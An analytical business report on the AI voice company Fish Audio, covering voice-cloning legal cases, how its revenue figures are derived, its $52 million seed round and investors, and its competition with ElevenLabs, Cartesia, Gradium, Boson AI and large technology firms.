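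A clone can meet the labelling rules and still violate the actress's rights, since a label doesn't show that she agreed. Fish Audio's terms forbid users from passing off generated speech as entirely human, but only encourage them to disclose that AI made it. Professional users in the EU may have a stricter legal duty to disclose than the terms impose.

On 30 September 2026, the Tokyo District Court recognised a right to one's voice for the first time in Japan (Yamaguchi, 2026, *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case*). The anime actor Kenjiro Tsuda had objected to a TikTok account that used an AI imitation of his voice in more than 180 videos. The defence argued that the voice merely sounded like him. The judge held that using a voice without permission infringes publicity rights when the user obviously intends to exploit its commercial appeal.

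Tsuda nevertheless lost the case. The court dismissed his demand because the videos were already gone from TikTok and its servers (V, 2026, *Voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda's lawsuit over AI voice cloning dismissed*). The court's reasoning should help other actors, but the outcome shows that a platform can sometimes avoid a court order by deleting the material first.

Financial penalties can also be small. An AI voice service that reproduced 63 *Genshin Impact* characters has to pay the game's developer, miHoYo, about $112,000, according to *AI voice service ordered to pay miHoYo $112K* (Zotomayor, 2026). That is less than $1,800 per character, while each French actor is demanding €20,000.

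## Revenue, investors and rivals

Damages on that scale would be a modest expense for a company with $21 million in annual recurring revenue. But Fish Audio hasn't explained how it calculates recurring revenue, so it's hard to tell how much money the $21 million represents.

### Where the revenue figures come from

The two earliest figures come from Hanabi AI's 2025 press release for S1. A launch post for S2 under the name Fish Audio (2026), dated 2 March, gives $10 million, presumably for February. This figure is the least certain because the post is not on the company's usual website, and the company may not run the site where it appears. Fish Audio gave $21 million in its July funding post.

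| Period | Revenue scaled to a year | Average growth per month |
|---|---|---|
| January to April 2025 | $400,000 to $5 million | 132% |
| April 2025 to February 2026 | $5 million to $10 million | 7% |
| February to July 2026 | $10 million to $21 million | 16% |

The method of counting may partly explain why revenue grew more than twelvefold in three months and then took ten months to double. Hanabi AI called its figure "annualized revenue", which a company can get by multiplying one month's sales by twelve. When S1 came out, the creator plan cost $15 a month or $120 a year. A customer who bought a year's subscription in April would add $120 to ARR, but $1,440 to April's sales multiplied by twelve. If Hanabi AI counted that way, a burst of yearly subscriptions would have inflated the April figure, and growth since then would be faster than the table shows.

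The faster growth after February coincides with the release of S2 in March. A better model probably helped, but Fish Audio doesn't break down its revenue by model.

ARR doesn't account for costs or for how many customers will leave. "Recurring" also describes subscriptions better than API sales, because a developer who pays by the byte can stop at any time. If a studio spent $5,000 on a single audiobook in July and never returned, multiplying July's sales by twelve would still include $60,000 from that studio.

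If revenue rose smoothly between the reported figures, Fish Audio took in about $11 million in the twelve months to July 2026. As a private company, it doesn't have to publish accounts that would confirm this.

### Two ratios and a missing valuation

The $52 million round is about 2.5 times Fish Audio's ARR. The company has 22 employees, so its ARR per person is about $0.95 million, which is high for a software company. But GPUs may be a larger expense than staff. At $3 an hour each, its roughly 500 GPUs would cost about $13 million a year, though the actual cost is probably lower because many of them are cheaper cards than the H200. A company that runs its own models can spend most of its revenue even with very few employees.

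Neither ratio shows what investors think the company is worth. That depends on the share of the company they bought:

$$\text{valuation after the round} = \frac{\text{money invested}}{\text{share sold}}$$

Fish Audio hasn't disclosed what share of the company investors received for their $52 million, and neither SiliconANGLE nor The Next Web gives a valuation in its report on the round. A 10% stake would value the company at $520 million, and a 20% stake would value it at $260 million.

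*Hanabi AI Inc*, a page in the business directory ToolJunction, lists a valuation of $500 million, but it cites no source and assigns the figure to a "2025 round", although the $52 million it lists was announced in July 2026. The valuation is plausible, since it would mean the investors bought about 10% of the company at 24 times its annual recurring revenue, but it could just as easily be a guess.

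### The 8 million users

In its funding post, Fish Audio counts more than 8 million "creators, developers, and enterprises on the platform", which suggests accounts on its own service. The Next Web describes the same 8 million as people who use the models through either the hosted platform or the open-weight releases. If that description is right, the figure is partly an estimate, because Fish Audio can count its own accounts but not the people who run S2 Pro on their own computers. Downloads are only a rough guide to that number, since one person may download the model several times and a whole company may share one download.

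The earlier figures don't show whether the 8 million users are a monthly count or a running total. Hanabi AI reported 420,000 monthly users in April 2025, and the S2 launch post gave 3.5 million users in March 2026 without specifying a period. A monthly count leaves out people who signed up and never came back. If the 3.5 million and 8 million figures include everyone who ever opened an account, part of the apparent growth since April 2025 comes from the change of measure.

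Most of Fish Audio's 8 million users pay nothing. The company says developers and enterprises bring in two-thirds of its revenue, or about $14 million a year, which leaves about $7 million from creators. That would be about 39,000 people if every paying creator were on a $15 monthly plan, or about 58,000 if each paid $120 a year, and both numbers are less than 1% of users. Some creators pay for more expensive plans, which would make the number of subscribers smaller.

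A low share of paying users is normal for a service with a free version, but it means the 8 million figure measures reach and is a poor guide to how many people would miss the service if it closed.

### Who the customers are

The two-thirds figure combines developers and enterprises, and Fish Audio doesn't say how the $14 million divides between them. A developer can be one person with an API key and a $10 balance, while an enterprise customer might sign a yearly contract for thousands of hours of speech. The figure isn't comparable to the 55% of revenue that ElevenLabs (2026) reports in the announcement of its latest valuation, because that share covers only enterprises.

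In its press release, Fish Audio names six business customers: HeyGen, Retell, LiveKit, OpenArt, Telnyx and Sanas. OpenArt makes tools for AI images and video, Telnyx sells phone and messaging services to developers, and Sanas changes callers' accents in real time. All six are technology companies that build speech into their own products. Having them as customers is good evidence that Fish Audio's API works well enough for specialists, but Fish Audio doesn't reveal how much any of them spends.

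Several of these customers are also sales channels. A business that builds a phone agent with LiveKit can choose Fish Audio for the voice, so LiveKit brings Fish Audio customers it would otherwise have to find itself. But the business can later switch to another voice supplier without leaving LiveKit.

Fish Audio also wants to sell to hospitals, banks and other regulated organisations. It offers to install its models on a customer's own computers, retain no customer data, and set up the service to comply with HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health records. These options remove common reasons for a security team to reject a supplier. But none of the six named customers is a bank or a hospital, and the large bank that Cao mentioned to Turner is unnamed and may not be a customer.

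### Coreline, Capital Today and the other investors

Coreline Ventures began as the team that made the earliest-stage investments at DCM Ventures, a Silicon Valley firm with more than $4.2 billion under management. DCM announced that it would spin the team off under Osuke Honda, who had been at DCM for 17 years, and expected the new firm's first fund to invest mostly in Japan. According to F4 Fund, the spin-off happened in 2025, and Coreline invests in the United States, Japan and South Korea.

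Honda has mostly invested in consumer internet and business software. DCM's *Osuke Honda 本多央輔* lists investments in Kakao, the South Korean messaging company, and in Sansan and Freee, two Japanese makers of business software. Fish Audio is based in California, but it fits Coreline's interests because its first public model generated Japanese speech and many of its early users were fans of anime and VTubers.

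F4 Fund describes Coreline as a firm that concentrates its money in a few companies, and its role in this round is consistent with that. The size of Coreline's fund and its contribution to the round aren't public, but a small firm can't lead a $52 million round without committing a large share of its fund. DCM's third seed fund, raised before the split, was $100 million. If Coreline's fund is about the same size and it contributed $15 million, Fish Audio would account for 15% of the fund.

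In the press release, Honda said that voice is becoming "the default interface for AI" and praised Fish Audio for its performance, languages, emotional expression and cost. The praise for cost is the best supported, since Fish Audio charges far less than most well-known specialists. His claim that Fish Audio is the default choice for creators, developers and enterprises worldwide is much harder to believe, since ElevenLabs has far more revenue. Honda had also just bought part of the company, which gives him a reason to promote it.

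Capital Today, the other lead investor, is a Chinese venture capital firm that Kathy Xu founded in 2005. It is best known for its early investment in the online retailer JD.com. Fish Audio's press release includes no quote from Capital Today, so the firm's reasons for investing are unknown.

Among the smaller investors, HF0 knew Fish Audio best because Fish Audio had gone through its residency. HF0 also joined a $7 million seed round for AvatarOS, which works in the neighbouring market of 3D virtual avatars. Fish Audio names Play Time and the remaining firms but doesn't describe them, and it doesn't say how much any investor contributed.

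### Why call it a seed?

Fish Audio's round is many times larger than an ordinary seed round. The table compares it with rounds reported by Herrera, Fortune (2025), Garfinkle (2025) in *Cartesia, voice AI startup, raises $64 million Series A*, and SiliconANGLE (2025) in *Audio language model startup Gradium raises $70M*.

| Company | Business | Date | Label | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot Protocol | Networking for AI agents | July 2026 | Seed | $4.5 million |
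| Liminal Experiences | Games | March 2025 | Seed | $5.8 million |
| AvatarOS | Virtual avatars | March 2025 | Seed | $7 million |
| AudioShake | Audio processing | October 2025 | Seed | $14 million |
| Paper | Design software | July 2026 | Series A | $34 million |
| AegisAI | Email security | July 2026 | Series A | $36 million |
| **Fish Audio** | **Speech** | **July 2026** | **Seed** | **$52 million** |
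| Cartesia | Speech | March 2025 | Series A | $64 million |
| Gradium | Speech | December 2025 | Seed | $70 million |

The business press reported all of these deals, and it favours large rounds, so the typical seed round is probably at the lower end of the table or below it. Fish Audio raised 7 to 12 times as much as the three smallest rounds in the table, and about 50% more than two Series A rounds from the same week.

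The label "seed" makes more sense if it refers to the order of funding rounds. Fish Audio had paid for most of its growth out of revenue and hasn't announced any earlier round, so its first large one became the seed. AudioShake used the term similarly, when it already had more than 40 enterprise customers and a chief executive who had been in the job since 2021.

Calling the round a seed may also have suited the investors, since Coreline says its purpose is to make pre-seed and seed investments. For Fish Audio, the label fits its story of a company celebrating its first anniversary and leaves the name "Series A" free for a later, possibly larger round. These motives are guesses, because neither Cao nor Honda has explained the choice. What the investors own depends on the contracts they signed, whatever the round is called.

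Gradium's $70 million round shows that speech companies, too, can raise this much at the start. The company was three months old when it announced the round, although it already had some revenue. Its founders had come from Kyutai, a non-profit research lab in Paris, and its backers included Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Gradium's investors were paying mainly for a research team, whereas Fish Audio's put in less money and got a business with proven sales. That makes $52 million look less extravagant for a seed round.

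### The distance to ElevenLabs

ElevenLabs is the largest specialist in the field and the rival Fish Audio most often compares itself with. It started in 2022 with a first round that valued it at $9 million. In February 2026, it raised $500 million, almost ten times what Fish Audio raised in July, at a valuation of $11 billion.

ElevenLabs's valuation has since doubled to $22 billion, in a $300 million tender offer announced on 30 September. In a tender offer, investors buy shares that employees already own, so the money goes to the employees rather than the company. The $500 million ElevenLabs raised in February is therefore a better measure than its new valuation of what it could spend competing with Fish Audio.

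Reports of ElevenLabs' revenue differ slightly. Its chief executive, Mati Staniszewski, put ARR at over $330 million at the end of 2025, according to *ElevenLabs rockets to $330 million in annual revenue* (Gülen, 2026). The Chinese news article *语音AI公司ElevenLabs完成3亿美元员工股份回购 估值220亿美元* (乐天, 2026) gives the year-end figure as $350 million and reports that ARR passed $500 million within the first four months of 2026.

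| | Fish Audio | ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|
| Latest reported ARR | $21 million (July 2026) | Over $500 million (by April 2026) |
| Average monthly growth in 2026 | 16% (February to July) | 9% (January to April) |
| Largest announced funding round | $52 million | $500 million |
| Latest valuation | Not disclosed | $22 billion |

Fish Audio is growing faster than ElevenLabs in percentage terms, which is easier from a small base, but it is falling further behind in dollars. ElevenLabs added about $150 million of ARR in four months, seven times Fish Audio's total ARR in July.

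ElevenLabs is also well ahead in the market Fish Audio plans to enter. Its voice agents handle more than 15 million conversations a week, three times as many as in February, for customers including Stripe, Deutsche Telekom and the government of Ukraine. It sends engineers to large customers to adapt the agents for them. In September it hired Ashley Kramer, who had worked on enterprise sales at OpenAI, to run its sales. Fish Audio, which had 22 employees when it announced its round, is only now building an enterprise sales team.

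### Gradium, Cartesia and Boson AI

A second group of speech companies is closer to Fish Audio in size. All of them have raised more than $52 million, and each competes with Fish Audio in an area that Fish Audio considers a strength.

Cartesia came out of Stanford's AI lab in 2023 and had raised $91 million by March 2025, a total that may have grown since. Its strength is speed. Karan Goel, the chief executive, told Garfinkle that the company had cut the delay of its Sonic model from 90 to 45 milliseconds, and more than 10,000 customers were already using it. When Fish Audio announced its round more than a year later, The Next Web put the delay of S2.1 Pro at about 70 milliseconds. S3 Pro has since brought Fish Audio's figure down to about 40, although the two companies may not measure the delay in the same way.

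Boson AI competes on price and control. Alex Smola, a former Amazon scientist, founded it three years ago, and it has raised $70 million from backers including the venture arm of Temasek, a Singaporean investment firm. The company told Herrera that its live audio models cost a tenth as much as others. If that is even roughly true, Fish Audio can't count on being the cheapest choice for voice agents. Like Fish Audio, Boson AI lets large customers run its models in their own data centres, and it is pursuing clients in finance and healthcare.

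Gradium and Fish Audio have the same next goal, to build language models that work directly with sound. Gradium's founders developed the idea at Kyutai before starting the company, whereas Fish Audio still listed no audio-understanding model publicly in early December. Gradium's first models covered only five languages, so Fish Audio has an advantage with customers who need many.

### Competition from the largest technology companies

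Google, Alibaba and ByteDance don't need to make a profit on speech, so they can sell it cheaply or include it in a product people already use.

The immediate threat from ByteDance's new voice model is to Fish Audio's income from creators in China. According to TechNode's *ByteDance launches Seed TTS 3.0 with more than 1,000 voices* (2026), the model supports more than 100 languages and 17 Chinese dialects and can clone a voice from a few seconds of audio. It can also keep a speaker's voice the same across languages, which is useful for dubbing. ByteDance is adding it to Jianying, its popular Chinese video editor, so people who edit videos there can also narrate them there and have less reason to pay for a separate service.

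Alibaba is both a rival and a supplier to Fish Audio. It released Qwen3-TTS with open weights, and Nari Labs sells access to it for less than Fish Audio charges. But Fish Audio built S2 on Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and used another Qwen model to help annotate the training audio. Starting from Qwen3-4B saved Fish Audio the cost of training a language model from scratch, but anyone with enough audio and skill can do the same, and Fish Audio would have to find another base if Alibaba stopped releasing its models.

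Google has an advantage because many businesses already buy computing from it and can add speech to the same bill. Its expressive text-to-speech model costs only slightly more than Fish Audio's, so Google customers would save little by switching. Among American companies, OpenAI may be an even more direct competitor for voice agents. Herrera writes that OpenAI wants to be the default choice for app developers, whom Fish Audio has tried to win with free access. Microsoft is concentrating on workplace software and Meta on wearable devices, so they overlap less with Fish Audio's current business.

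### The case for the investment

Fish Audio has built competitive models with little money. It released five models in what it calls its first year, with no more than 22 employees. It funded this work mainly from its own revenue and could plausibly do more with $52 million, although larger teams tend to be less efficient.

Demand is also rising quickly enough to support several companies, so Fish Audio can benefit without overtaking ElevenLabs. The number of conversations ElevenLabs' agents handle tripled in about seven months, and the company's annual recurring revenue grew by more than 40% in four months.

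Suppose investors paid $52 million for 20% of Fish Audio, valuing it at $260 million, and want its value to grow tenfold to $2.6 billion. In February, investors valued ElevenLabs at about 31 times its year-end ARR. At that multiple, Fish Audio would need an ARR of about $83 million, four times its July figure. If the multiple fell to 10, it would need $260 million, more than twelve times its July figure. Later funding rounds would reduce the investors' share, so Fish Audio would need an even higher ARR to give them a tenfold return. Their return therefore depends on both Fish Audio's growth and how highly the market values speech companies in a few years.

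The Next Web argues that investors are really buying the community and its library of voices. The revenue figures only partly support this. The library probably matters most to creators, who bring in a third of the revenue, while a business with a phone agent needs one good voice and a reliable service. Developers may use library voices too, so the library could account for more than a third of revenue. The library also carries the legal risk of voices that people uploaded without consent, so investors who value it highly should worry about that risk more than those who value the API.

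### The case against, and the speed of change

Fish Audio sells its best-known product cheaply and gives a version of it away. Low prices attract customers, but the company has to produce far more speech than an expensive rival to earn the same revenue. If competitors cut their prices, Fish Audio would have less room to lower its own than a company that charges three times as much.

A lead in quality doesn't last long either. When Hanabi AI launched S1 in June 2025, it cited results from Hugging Face's TTS Arena, a public voting site, as evidence that S1 beat ElevenLabs, OpenAI and Cartesia in key areas. Fish Audio will retire S1 at the end of December 2026, about eighteen months after its launch. In the Speech Arena, at least four models held or shared first place between June and December 2026. ElevenLabs said in September that its v4 models were leading independent benchmarks. Nine weeks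 later, and a day after ByteDance released Seed TTS 3.0, Fish Audio introduced S3 Pro, which had placed first in a pronunciation test from the same testing company.

This turnover is expensive for investors even when Fish Audio is ahead. A speech company has to train a replacement for its best model every few months, so it has only that long to earn back the cost of each one. Rivals with more money can make more attempts. But frequent changes at the top also allow a small company to catch up, as Fish Audio did with S3 Pro after S2.1 Pro ranked 14th in August.

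Fish Audio's revenue depends partly on how easily customers can leave. Developers who reach Fish Audio through LiveKit or a similar service can often change the voice supplier in their settings, so they may switch to whichever model ranks highest. A hospital that has installed the models on its own computers would need a new security review and contract before switching. Such installations would protect Fish Audio's revenue better than first place on a leaderboard, so the enterprise sales team is one of the more important uses of the $52 million.
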